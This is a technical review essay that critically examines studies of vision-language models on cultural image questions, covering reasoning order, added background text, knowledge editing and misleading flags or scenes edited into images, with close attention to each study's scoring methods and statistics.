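Mousi and colleagues explain why reasoning first can do harm by describing how Qwen3-VL-32B judged a statement about a photograph of chicken biryani. The statement, which the answer key marks true, is that star anise is "commonly used" in Middle Eastern cooking and can be seen in the dish. When the model answered first, it accepted the statement and cited the star-shaped pods on the rice. When it reasoned first, it again identified the pods but rejected the statement, arguing that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking.

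Mousi and colleagues conclude that reasoning had shifted the focus from what the picture shows to what is typical of a cuisine. They think a model that reasons first explores other interpretations and adds conditions the task does not require, while answering first keeps it focused on the image.

The example does not support that conclusion well. The statement makes two claims, one about the picture and one about Middle Eastern cooking, so the model was right to check both. It is debatable whether star anise is "commonly used" in the region, and the answer key may be harder to defend than the model's answer.

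The example also illustrates the wrong kind of error, because the model rejected a statement that the answer key marks true, which removes the image from the calculation of the counterfactual hallucination rate. The paper's two other examples are of the same kind. In one, the model decides that a doll's pitcher and an orange item are a single object and rejects a statement that mentions both. If reasoning mainly made models stricter, they would reject more false statements too, and the rate would tend to fall. But in the dialects, the share of false statements that Fanar-Oryx rejected dropped from 92% to 74%.

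### Unreadable answers that count as hallucinations

Some of the apparent harm from reasoning may come from the scoring. In the preprint of *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, any reply that does not follow the required format counts as wrong, so a misformatted reply to a false statement is scored the same as accepting the statement. Such replies are more likely when the model has to write several sentences of reasoning before its answer.

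Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, found this problem with general images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B broke the required format more often when it gave its reasons before its answer, for example by declining all the listed options. *Mitigating Multilingual Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that irrelevant replies to yes-or-no questions about objects were rare in English but common in other languages.

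*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) shows how much scoring can affect a measured hallucination rate. It compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one trained to reason before answering and one not, on 1,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture. The object was absent in half of them. The reasoning version wrongly answered "yes" 34 times, against 51 for the other version, so it hallucinated less. But it gave no clear answer to another 157 questions about absent objects. If those counted as hallucinations, its total would be 191, and reasoning would appear to have made the model hallucinate almost four times as often.

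Mousi and colleagues do not report how many replies were unreadable. When AIN reasoned first in Standard Arabic, the share of true statements it accepted fell from 95% to 71%, and the share of false ones it rejected fell from 60% to 54%. Unreadable replies could have contributed to both drops, since they would lower both shares. They can't fully explain Fanar-Oryx's results in the dialects, because it accepted more true statements as well as more false ones.

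Even without formatting problems, the effect of reasoning first depends on the model. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks resembles M2CQA because the model must decide whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They scored each type of case from 0 to 100, penalising both missed cases and false alarms. On contradictions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 79.2 when it reasoned first and 52.1 when it answered first. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, did better when it answered first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 when it reasoned first. The order made much less difference after both models had trained on examples with explanations.

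Reasoning hurt all five models in the newspaper and magazine experiment, but this is not a general rule, because its effect on a model also varies with the task. *PRISM-Bench* (2025) reports that when models had to find the first mistake in a written solution to a visual puzzle, reasoning first lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 20.7 points and raised Llama 3.2 11B's by 14.2 points.

### How far to trust a rate of 0.10

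With 9,990 images, a rate of 0.10 has a margin of error from chance of only about 0.006. The answer key is a bigger source of doubt, because GPT-4.1 wrote it and people checked only a 15% sample of the items. Two annotators judged whether each sampled statement was correct, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed on an average of 77.5% of statements: 78.4% of the true ones, and 80.3% and 73.8% of the two sets of counterfactual ones.

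When two annotators disagree on a statement, at least one of them departs from the key, so disagreement on 22.5% of statements means that the average annotator departed from it on at least 11%. Qwen3-VL-32B departed from it on only about 6% of the English statements, so it matched the key better than the annotators did. One reason may be that it describes images in some of the same ways as GPT-4.1. Another may be that the instructions told annotators to mark a statement incorrect if it relied on outside knowledge, which would lead them to mark many true statements about culture incorrect.

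Mousi and colleagues attribute most disagreements to subtle visual differences and fine cultural distinctions, not to systematic mistakes. They do not report how often the final human verdict contradicted the answer key. If 5% of the images had a "false" statement that was actually true, a model that judged every statement correctly would still score a rate of about 0.05, half of Qwen3-VL-32B's 0.10 in English. Errors in the key could easily explain the gap between Qwen3-VL-32B and Fanar-Oryx, which scored 0.12 in English, but not AIN's rise from 0.14 in English to 0.79 in the dialects.

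## Accurate background text that helps or harms

In experiments since 2024, adding accurate background text to prompts has raised some models' scores, made no difference to others and lowered some by a wide margin. An encyclopedia's definition of a khanjar, for example, would be expected to help a model that has never learned the word. It should also be safer to add than a false premise or a remark about a restaurant, because it is true whatever weapon the photograph shows.

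### Stored and supplied knowledge

A model can draw on two kinds of knowledge. *Stored knowledge*, also called parametric knowledge, is in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Supplied knowledge* comes with the prompt, for example as a Wikipedia paragraph. Retraining a model to store more facts about rarely photographed cultures is expensive, so supplying those facts in the prompt is an attractive alternative.

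Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *CROPE*, measured both kinds with 1,060 yes-or-no questions. One of them asks whether a picture shows injera, a spongy sour flatbread from Ethiopia and Eritrea. The picture shows ugali, an East African porridge, so the answer is no. The models got each question in up to four conditions:

- with no added context, so that they had only stored knowledge;
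- with Wikipedia's summary of the concept in the question;
- with an example photograph of that concept and its caption;
- with both the summary and the photograph.

The added summary was always about the concept in the question, here injera, regardless of what the picture showed. The right answer was "no" for 65% of the questions, and for those the summary accurately described something that was not in the picture.

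Nikandrou and colleagues started from concepts that native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish had named as typical of their cultures. For each language, they kept the 40 concepts with Wikipedia pages in the fewest languages. Cats, for example, have a page in 267 languages, while the thavil, a South Indian drum, has one in 11. For the "no" questions, they looked for similar concepts in a database and asked a language model for more, then picked those that PaliGemma, a small VLM, was most likely to accept by mistake. Three speakers of the relevant language checked each question.

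### A correct summary that led to more false alarms

The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed concepts and false alarms. Always answering "no" would score about 39, and always answering "yes" would score about 26. Without context, the open models scored between about 62 and 79, compared with 82 to 88 on a standard test with everyday objects. GPT-4o scored about 89 on both.

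These results cover ten of the 17 open models, all from 2024 or slightly earlier. Two of them could not accept a second image.

| Model | No context | Summary | Example picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 79.1 | 53.2 | – | – |
| VILA | 74.9 | 68.7 | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 74.4 | 67.1 | 49.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 74.1 | 64.7 | 77.3 | 75.8 |
| Mantis | 70.8 | 58.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
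| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 70.7 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| Idefics2 | 70.6 | 53.7 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| XGen-MM | 69.2 | 52.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| PaliGemma | 68.9 | 28.1 | – | – |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 | 64.7 | 57.8 | 66.9 | 71.9 |

The summary alone made all 17 models answer "yes" more often and lowered their scores by 5 to 41 points. PaliGemma's score fell close to what a model would get by always answering "yes". According to the paper's text, the summary improved XGen-MM, InternLM-XComposer and Qwen2-VL, but the detailed results show that these three improved only when they had an example picture. Qwen2-VL's gain is also no larger than the score differences between the three prompt wordings that the researchers averaged.

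Models may give the extra "yes" answers because text next to a picture usually describes it. A reader who finds a paragraph about injera beside a photograph of food will assume that the food is injera. In this test that inference is wrong, because the paragraph describes injera in general and provides no evidence that this plate holds any. Unlike a deliberately false caption, the paragraph contains no error that the model could detect.

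The summaries also vary in how much they describe appearance. The one for the siheyuan, a traditional Chinese courtyard house, mentions where such houses stand and that many now lack modern amenities, which does little to help recognise one.

### Easier questions and human readers

To test whether the longer prompt itself was the problem, Nikandrou and colleagues made an easier version in which the wrong concept came from a different category, such as a drink when the picture showed an animal. The summary helped most models on this version or hurt them very little. They could use it to rule out something obviously different, but not to tell apart two similar drums or foods. But the summary hurt PaliGemma, Llama 3.2 and Molmo about as much on the easy questions as on the hard ones, so the extra length may have been the problem for these three.

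The researchers also recruited three groups of 36 people who mostly did not know the concepts. Each person answered ten questions from a set of 100, half with the answer "yes" and half with the answer "no". The group given the summary scored 73.1, the group given the example picture scored 74.5, and the group given both scored 80.9.

Nikandrou and colleagues contrast this with the models, but the patterns are partly alike. People who had only the summary leaned toward "yes", as the models did, giving that answer 63% of the time when it was correct only half the time. Of the eight models that could take a second picture, all improved when the picture was added to the summary, and five improved when the summary was added to the picture. The more important difference is that five of the eight would have done better without either the summary or the second picture. There is no matching figure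 for people, because nobody answered without context.

### Knowing about a concept without recognising it

A summary can help only if the model lacks the information in it. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (October 2026) separated two reasons for failure: the model may know nothing about a concept, or it may know about it but fail to recognise it in a picture. They tested newer models on 1,090 concepts with 3,216 photographs.

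For the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, a model first had to say what the word means and then name the instrument in a photograph. It also had to answer factual questions, such as in which region people commonly play the instrument at weddings. Each question came in two forms, one that used the name "nadaswaram" and one that showed the photograph and referred to "this wind instrument".

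| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Names the concept in a picture | Factual questions with the name | Factual questions with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 36.3% | 47.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.2% | 31.9% | 31.1% | 21.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 43.1% | 52.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 44.6% | 67.7% | 40.2% |

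The larger Qwen model could describe many more concepts than the smaller one but recognised hardly any more of them. The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because a rough definition is easier to give than an exact name. The last two are a fairer comparison, because both forms of the question require the same fact. But the researchers removed questions that GPT-5.2 could answer without the picture, which probably lowers GPT-5.2's score in the last column.

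Nikandrou and colleagues conclude that knowledge from text and recognition from images are "largely decoupled", partly because the correlations between the two are weak (0.16 to 0.37). Models are still more likely to recognise a concept they can describe, though the link is far from reliable. GPT-5.2 recognised concepts it could describe 22 percentage points more often than concepts it could not, and for Qwen3-VL 8B the difference was 21 points. The correlation was no stronger for the best models, but that is partly a result of how correlation is calculated. GPT-5.2's correlation was lower than Qwen3-VL 8B's (0.18 against 0.29) because GPT-5.2 could describe nearly every concept, which left few that it could not describe for comparison.

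This helps explain why an example picture helped some of the 2024 models more than a paragraph of text did. A model that can already define a nadaswaram gains little from another definition, but it still needs to link the name to the instrument's appearance. A summary that describes the instrument's shape could still help, since even GPT-5.2 scored only 69% on text-only questions about what the concepts look like.

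Pictures can make cultural questions easier. Tan and colleagues found that 12 models averaged 69.8% on multiple-choice questions with an image and 52.0% on reworded text-only versions. They suggest the images contained cultural cues that the short text questions lacked.

### Correcting the model instead of the prompt

Nikandrou and colleagues then tried to fix the recognition errors by *knowledge editing*, which usually means changing a few of a model's parameters to correct one fact. They compared eight methods, including ordinary further training, on two Qwen3-VL models and Gemma 3 12B. After a single correction, the model named the concept in the photograph used for that correction 84% to 100% of the time, depending on the method.

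The correction rarely carried over to related questions. The edited models scored only 7% to 28% on factual questions about the same picture and on text questions about the concept's appearance, and most of their answers did not change. For the smallest model, editing corrected 48 answers to questions about appearance but made 61 correct ones wrong. Many successive corrections also interfered with one another, and after 250, two of the training methods had brought the Qwen models' average scores close to zero.

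One of the eight methods, IKE, puts worked examples in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters, so it is a form of supplied knowledge. With these examples, the models named the concept correctly at least 96% of the time, even in new photographs. But they scored only 23% to 32% on keeping unrelated answers unchanged, while most other methods scored above 70%. Nikandrou and colleagues call this an inability to make use of examples in text and compare it with their 2024 result. Overuse seems a better description, since the models applied the examples almost perfectly to relevant questions but also applied them to unrelated ones.

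### Articles chosen to fit the picture

In practice, background text often comes from a *retriever*, a program that searches a collection for documents relevant to the user's picture or question. In *RAVENEA*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested seven retrievers with 17 VLMs on 1,868 images from China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, Russia, South Korea and Spain. For each image, a search of English Wikipedia produced ten candidate articles, and annotators judged whether each matched the image's country, topic and visible content.

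The models answered four-option questions from Romero and colleagues' CVQA and wrote captions. Each prompt included the first 256 words of the article that the retriever ranked highest. These are the averages for all 17 models:

| Retriever | Top article relevant | Questions right | Captions naming the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.1% | 57.5% |
| CLIP, trained on RAVENEA | 72.1% | 73.3% | 68.8% |
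| CLIP | 60.9% | 71.9% | 65.1% |
| SigLIP2, trained on RAVENEA | 57.1% | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| SigLIP2 | 54.7% | 71.0% | 54.8% |
| VisualBERT | 46.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| VL-T5 | 39.9% | 66.1% | 57.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 37.5% | 67.9% | 56.8% |

The best retriever raised accuracy on questions by 6 points and the caption score by 11. The three retrievers that found a relevant article less than half the time made almost no difference on average.

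Three models account for most of the gain on questions. With the best retriever, Qwen3-VL 2B rose from 37.8% to 69.4%, Phi-4 Multimodal from 42.6% to 69.4% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 52.6% to 69.9%. The other 14 models gained about 2 points on average. LLaVA-OneVision 7B fell from 62.7% to 50.2%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 86.6% to 86.1%. The published percentages suggest a test of 209 questions, so GPT-4.1's loss would be one answer.

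When a worse retriever, the untrained SigLIP2, chose the articles, GPT-4.1's score fell to 82.8%, a difference of eight questions. *M4-RAG*, a much larger test with more than 80,000 image-question pairs, reports a similar pattern: retrieved text consistently helps smaller models but often makes larger ones worse. It also reports substantial drops in performance when the prompt or the retrieved text is not in English.

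The caption result is narrow because Li and colleagues' own score only records whether a caption names the country or uses its adjective, such as "Nigerian". An article about Nigerian architecture gives the model that word, and the prompt with the article also repeats the instruction to name the country. On ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with a human caption, the average fell from 18.0 to 15.3 with the best retriever. The researchers defend their score by showing that it agreed with human preferences better than the standard measures did, but they compared them on only ten images.

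### Unrelated articles and random letters

Li and colleagues checked whether any extra text would have had the same effect. For 12 of the models, they replaced the retrieved article with one about a country outside the test, or with strings of random letters:

| Added text | Questions right | Captions naming the country |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 54.4% |
| Random letters | 62.3% | 51.2% |
| Unrelated article | 60.6% | 48.8% |
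| Article from the best retriever | 71.2% | 67.7% |

The gains therefore depend on what the article contains. Even text with no content lowered scores on the questions by almost 4 points, so a good article has to help enough to offset the distraction it causes. The first 256 words of one article usually worked at least as well as the whole article or three whole articles, and the longer versions reduced the small models' scores the most.

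Even a relevant article can be of little use. One question shows a cathedral and a statue and asks for the name of the square. The accompanying article lists ninth-century building projects, beginning with temples in Java and Korea, and mentions the cathedral of Oviedo, in Spain, only in passing. The prompt still tells the model to use the culture that the picture and the document share. Such an article can distract a model that already knows the square, but cannot help it.

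### Differences between countries

With the best retriever, most models did worst on questions about Nigeria and Indonesia. On questions about Spain, the models' scores differed by up to 50 points. In their captions, the models named the country most often for Indian pictures and least often for Mexican ones. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that each model has its own cultural biases.

That may be right, but the samples are small. With only about 30 questions per country, one model's score for a country has a margin of error of around 16 points. Many of the smaller gaps could be chance, but a 50-point gap is too large for that. The captions are even weaker evidence, because their scores are consistent with a test of only 49 images.

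Wikipedia searches were also less likely to find relevant background text for some of the countries where a model might need it. Annotators reported that a relevant article was missing from the ten candidates for 26% of the Mexican images and 20% of the Korean ones, but for none of the Spanish or Russian ones.

### The country's name as background

The shortest useful background is a country's name. Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Afri-MCQA*, collected about 7,500 questions and answers in English and 15 African languages, all by native speakers. They ran the questions with and without a sentence saying that the question was relevant to, for example, Ethiopia. These are the averages for the English versions:

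| Model | Multiple choice, without | Multiple choice, with | Open-ended, without | Open-ended, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 78.7% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.8% | 58.8% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.9% | 58.8% | 16.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 55.5% | 55.2% | 19.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3n 2B | 53.3% | 51.5% | 12.5% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 49.8% | 49.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |
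| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 48.4% | 50.7% | 9.5% | 13.6% |

(The paper prints 8.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni 7B in the last column, but its scores for the individual languages average 14.8%.)

Naming the country made little difference when the answer options were listed. Without options, it added 2 to 4 points for every open model, a relative increase of more than 40% for the weakest. In WorldCuisines, giving GPT-4o the right location also helped far more without options. But naming the country doesn't help a model that can't understand the question. When the open-ended questions were in African languages such as Amharic, the open models scored only about 2% to 7% with or without the country.

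Gemini's average multiple-choice score was unchanged when the country's name was added, but its scores on individual sets of questions did change. They rose in 11 of the 15 sets, but fell by 21 points in the South African set and 5 in the Lesotho set. Without these two, Gemini gained about 2 points on average. When the South African and Lesotho questions were in Zulu and Sesotho, its scores instead rose by about 22 and 18 points with the country named. Swings of this size in opposite directions look more like a fault in some of the runs than an effect of the country's name.

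### Expert examples that lowered scores

Background text can also be an example of good work. In *VULCA-BENCH*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected expert critiques of 7,410 artworks from eight traditions, including Chinese painting and Islamic art. In one experiment, they showed four VLMs expert critiques from the same tradition before asking them to critique a new work. Most of the models did worse with the examples. DeepSeek-VL2's score fell by 41.3%, while the Claude models' scores changed by less than 2%.

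At least two of the four models were Claude models, so at most two can have had a large drop. The result is a reason for caution about particular models, but it doesn't show that expert examples harm VLMs in general.

The scoring also leaves room for doubt. In the main evaluation, a program searches each critique for keywords, such as "chiaroscuro" or "light-dark contrast" in Western painting, to count how many of the tradition's concepts it covers. About 78% of the program's hits are correct. If Yu and colleagues scored the example experiment the same way, a model could lose points by copying the examples' vocabulary and leaving out terms that suit the new picture. Such a model would have failed to adapt the example, which is different from failing to understand the art.

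### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ first in how the added text relates to the picture. The injera summary accompanies the question about injera regardless of the photograph. RAVENEA's retrievers select articles that seem to match the photograph, so an article selected by a good retriever is evidence of what the photograph shows. If the article is about Nigerian architecture, the building is probably Nigerian. An article selected by a bad retriever suggests the wrong place, much as a misleading remark does. An expert's critique of another painting, though accurate for that painting, may be false of the one in question.

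The harm also depends on the wrong concepts used, since most of it disappeared in CROPE when they were obviously different from the correct one. CROPE's yes-or-no format also penalises models that tend to agree. This tendency affects results less in RAVENEA, where the model must choose one of four answers.

Prompt length explains a smaller part of the harm. Adding random letters lowered accuracy by 4 points on average in RAVENEA, while adding Wikipedia summaries lowered CROPE scores by 5 to 41 points. The two scales differ, but length probably doesn't explain all of the 26 points lost by a model such as Llama 3.2. A single sentence naming an African country, which adds very little length, did almost no harm in English.

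The remaining difference is between the models. LLaVA-OneVision 7B, from 2024, was tested on both benchmarks and lost 14 points with CROPE's summaries and 12 with RAVENEA's best articles, so its difficulty with added text doesn't depend on how the text relates to the picture. Qwen2-VL 7B lost 9 points in CROPE, whereas its successor, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, gained 17 in RAVENEA. Newer models may use background text better, but the two Qwen models were tested on different benchmarks, and the newer one started from an unusually low score.

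CROPE tested summaries only on open models with at most 13 billion parameters, not on GPT-4o, the best model without context. The 2026 study reused some of CROPE's concepts but tested editing methods, so it doesn't show whether a current model would still answer "yes" to injera when given text about it. Running CROPE's four conditions on recent models, and adding a fifth with an article chosen to fit the picture, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text.

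## Misleading cues placed in the image instead of the text

A misleading cue can also be part of the picture. If a user photographs egg foo young beside a Japanese flag and asks "What is this dish called?", the flag suggests the wrong country, as the remark about a Japanese restaurant does, even though the question contains no wrong information. Three studies from 2025 tested such cues by keeping the question neutral and editing the image to change the person, add a flag or landmark, or put the food in a foreign street.

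### The person eating the kimchi

Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, tested whether models treat kimchi as the same dish when an Asian woman is eating it and when an African man is. They used an image editor to change the apparent ethnicity of people shown with food, clothes and other cultural items, then tested three models on the resulting 2,475 images from five cultures.

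Accuracy at naming the item's country fell by 7.64% on average. The largest fall was GPT-4o's on Azerbaijani clothes, from 79% to 21%. That result comes from 33 photographs and is the most extreme of many comparisons, but the 58-point drop is well beyond the margin of error of about 20 points.

Kim, Thu and colleagues accept that distortion from editing may explain part of the fall in accuracy. Their results suggest that this part is small, because accuracy fell by only 2.04% when the new ethnicity resembled the original culture, even though those pictures were edited too.

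The 79% may also overstate how well GPT-4o could identify the clothes themselves. Most photographs of Azerbaijani dress show Azerbaijanis, so the wearer is some evidence of the garment's origin. If GPT-4o was already relying on the wearer in the original photographs, changing the wearer would reveal a weakness that those photographs had hidden.

### Flags and landmarks beside 243 items

Patrick Amadeus Irawan, Ikhlasul Akmal Hanif and colleagues wanted cues less subjective than ethnicity, so they used flags and landmarks. For *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, released in November 2025, they collected pictures of 181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments. The paper gives the number of countries as 57 but lists 53.

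The team matched each item with others of the same type in four ways: by most similar description, least similar description, nearest country and farthest country. For lemper, an Indonesian rice snack, a similar item is sushi, so the misleading cue would be Japanese. They call the similar and nearby matches "hard" and the others "easy".

They then added the other country's flag, one of its landmarks, or both, using two methods:

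- **Pasting:** a small flag goes in the top right corner and a small photograph of the landmark in the bottom left. Neither is wider or taller than a fifth of the picture.
- **Generation:** the image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image redraws the item in a scene from the other country, with the flag or landmark in the background.

The full set has 5,451 images, including the 243 originals. The prompt asks for the item's original name and country of origin, so where the picture seems to have been taken should matter little. The team tested 11 models in 14 settings, including GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning.

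### Percentage points for the item's name

The paper summarises the damage in four percentages without saying whether they are points or relative changes. They match falls in percentage points in its detailed results, and all four concern the item's name:

| Published figure | Result it matches | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 18.4% for pasted flags | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 65.8% to 47.4% | −28% |
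| Up to 6.9% for pasted landmarks | Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 64.2% to 57.3% | −11% |
| 8.43% for pasting | Average of all settings | about −20% |
| 17.34% for generation | Average of all settings | about −40% |

The two "up to" figures are the largest drops only among cues chosen by distance. When cues were chosen by description, a pasted flag lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 20.8 points, and a pasted landmark lowered GPT-5's by 11.9.

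Flags and landmarks did more damage to answers about the country. Accuracy on the country fell by about 13.5 points on average with pasted cues and 24.5 with generated scenes, or roughly a quarter and a half of the correct answers. These results are for pasted flags:

| Model | Country right, no flag | Distant country's flag | Nearby country's flag | Wrong answers naming the distant flag's country | Wrong answers naming the nearby flag's country |
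|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 33.3% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 57.0% | 81.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 31.3% | 60.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 25.5% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 47.6% | 63.1% |

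A distant country's flag barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a nearby country's flag cut its correct answers by almost half. The odds standard predicts a difference in this direction. A picture of Indonesian batik is strong evidence against Brazil but weaker evidence against Malaysia, where textiles look similar, so a Malaysian flag can change the answer more easily. Qwen3-VL 8B, by contrast, gave the flag's country in most of its answers, whether that country was nearby or distant.

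Photographs also rarely have flags pasted on them. A user who added one would probably mean it as a label for the item, so a model that reads it that way is making a reasonable guess about the user's intent, but the experiment counts every such guess as an error. The paper reports no results with the correct flag, which would show whether models make good use of correct flags, or with a meaningless coloured square, which would show how much any pasted object distracts them.

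### What the generated scenes add

Irawan and colleagues conclude that generation is the more effective way to mislead a model, because the cue blends into the scene. But generation also redraws the item. They rated a sample of 130 generated images at 4.49 out of 5 for how natural the added elements look, but this score doesn't measure whether an expert could still identify the dish.

GPT-5's results suggest that redrawing the dish lowers accuracy, separately from any effect of the landmark. With high reasoning, GPT-5's country accuracy barely changed when a distant country's landmark was pasted into the image (66.4%), but it fell to 53.1% when the landmark appeared in a generated scene. Answers naming the landmark's country rose by only about 5 points, from 3% to 8% of all answers, so most of the 13.3 points of additional errors named some third country. The landmark can't easily explain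 those errors, but a redrawn dish with less distinctive details could. A generated scene with no national symbols would have measured the effect of redrawing directly.

The baseline is also imperfectly matched. The counts of altered images imply that most comparisons cover 211 of the 243 items, so the unaltered score includes some items that have no altered version.

### Wrong answers that name the flag's country

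The last two columns of the table above show what Irawan and colleagues call *distraction likelihood*:

distraction likelihood = wrong answers that name the cue's country ÷ all wrong answers

This measure resembles the share of cue-aligned errors, but its denominator includes errors the model would have made anyway. This makes a large difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With distant flags, it got 36.5% of the countries wrong and named the flag's country in 57% of those errors, or about 21% of all its answers. Its accuracy fell by only 2 points, so in most cases where it named the flag's country, the flag probably replaced one wrong answer with another.

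When the cue comes from a nearby country, a model may also name that country by coincidence. An uncertain model might guess Malaysia for Indonesian batik even with no flag in the image. InternVL3.5 8B's accuracy did not fall when the team pasted in a nearby country's landmark, but 26% of its wrong answers still named that country. The paper does not report how often models give the same wrong answer to the original image, so the share of wrong answers that name the cue's country can't establish that the cue caused an error, although the team says it does.

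Across models and world regions, distraction likelihood was higher where country accuracy was lower, with a correlation of −0.76. This is partly by definition, because every answer that switches from the right country to the flag's country lowers accuracy and raises distraction likelihood. The InternVL models were an exception. They were less accurate than the Qwen models but named the flag's country less often, because more of their wrong answers named other countries.

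When GPT-5's errors didn't follow the cue, it most often answered India (9.1%), China (6.7%) or Japan (3.0%). India and China were also among the three most frequent wrong answers of this kind for every other model. The team suspects that pictures from these countries are more common in the training data.

### More reasoning helped GPT-5

The paper's text says that reasoning gave no significant benefit and no extra resistance to misleading cues. Its detailed results for GPT-5 contradict this:

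| GPT-5 setting | Country right, no flag | Nearby country's pasted flag | Name right, no flag | Nearby country's pasted flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 66.7% | 49.8% | 56.4% | 44.5% |
| Low reasoning | 63.8% | 44.5% | 50.2% | 42.2% |
| Minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 35.1% | 46.5% | 30.8% |

With the flag, scores on the country were almost 15 points higher with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning (the margin of error is about 9 points). Without the flag, the gap was 3 points. The model is the same in each row, so differences in training can't explain the result. But reasoning lowered the scores of all five models that Wang, Cui and colleagues tested on false premises. Its effect may therefore depend on whether the misleading cue is an object in the picture or an assumption in the question.

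The team also read Gemini's reasoning in a sample of wrong answers. When the image included a flag, the reasoning usually addressed it first. For one embroidered garment, it identified the style as West or Central African, then settled on the Democratic Republic of the Congo because of the flag. A person unsure between several neighbouring countries might use a flag the same way. With a landmark, the reasoning sometimes included the point that the question was about where the item came from rather than where it was displayed. When a Romanian flag and the parliament building in Bucharest appeared together, it treated each as confirming the other and concluded "Definitely Romania". Across the accuracy scores, however, a flag and a landmark together reduced accuracy by no more than the sum of their separate effects. These examples can't show how often reasoning prevented an error, because the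 team examined only wrong answers.

### Attention to the flag

A VLM's *attention* weights determine how much each token contributes to the processing of another. Irawan and colleagues drew heat maps of these weights for Qwen3-VL 30B. In a picture of adobo, a Filipino stew, with a Brazilian flag, the flag received much more weight than the food. The weights on the image depended mainly on a few tokens in the prompt, especially geographical words, common function words and the tokens that mark the system's part of the input.

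The team then removed wording that seemed to direct attention to the background and told the model to identify the object itself, "not from surrounding cues". In some examples, the weights moved back to the object and the answer became correct. In one clothing example, the model got the country right and the name wrong with the old prompt, but got both wrong with the new one. The paper gives examples from this experiment but no accuracy figures. The gains could come from either the removed wording or the added instruction, since the team changed both at once.

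According to the paper, the shift in attention can directly explain the loss of accuracy. The heat maps are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. A stronger test would stop the model from using the flag's tokens and check whether the correct answer returns.

### A reversed formula and an unusual matching rule

For pairing items by description, the text defines a hard pair as the two most similar items, but the printed formula selects the two least similar. The text is almost certainly right, because the algorithm in the appendix finds the most similar item first, and the pairs labeled hard lowered accuracy more than the easy ones in most comparisons. The error remains in the version published in the CVPR 2026 Findings volume, but it does not seem to have affected the experiment.

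The scoring rule could affect the results. An answer counts as correct if its text appears anywhere within an accepted answer, so "Niger" would count as correct for "Nigeria", and "rice" for "fried rice". The rule can also be too strict. If the list of accepted answers contained only "adobo", "Filipino adobo" would be marked wrong because it is longer than the accepted name. A caption in the appendix describes the rule as exact matching, so it is unclear which rule the team applied.

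The same rule applies with and without the flag, so it distorts the scores more than the changes between them. It could still exaggerate a change if a flag led models to add explanations to their answers.

### The same dish in front of 50 backgrounds

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies less obvious cues, such as the Eiffel Tower behind a bowl of ramen. Its test set, CultureMix, starts from pictures of 247 foods from 30 countries. Some of the pictures come from WorldCuisines. Image editors removed everything around each food, then added a second food, one of 50 street or landmark scenes, or both. People checked the results and had faulty images redone.

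The question asks for the food's name and the country most closely associated with it. If there are two foods, it specifies the one on the left. These are the average scores of ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Picture | Images | Country right | Name right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One food, white background | 988 | 26.1% | 17.0% |
| Two foods, white background | 948 | 25.2% | 15.7% |
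| One food, street or landmark | 12,350 | 12.2% | 8.7% |
| Two foods, street or landmark | about 9,480 | 14.6% | 9.8% |

The 14% fall in the paper's abstract is the percentage-point change in country accuracy from the first row to the third. In relative terms, the models lost more than half of their correct answers. A second food made little difference.

On average, 15% of country answers switched to the country of the added food or background, and another 12% switched to a different country on the same continent. Accuracy was highest when the original food and the added element came from the same country and lowest when they came from different continents. This difference suggests that editing alone did not cause the errors.

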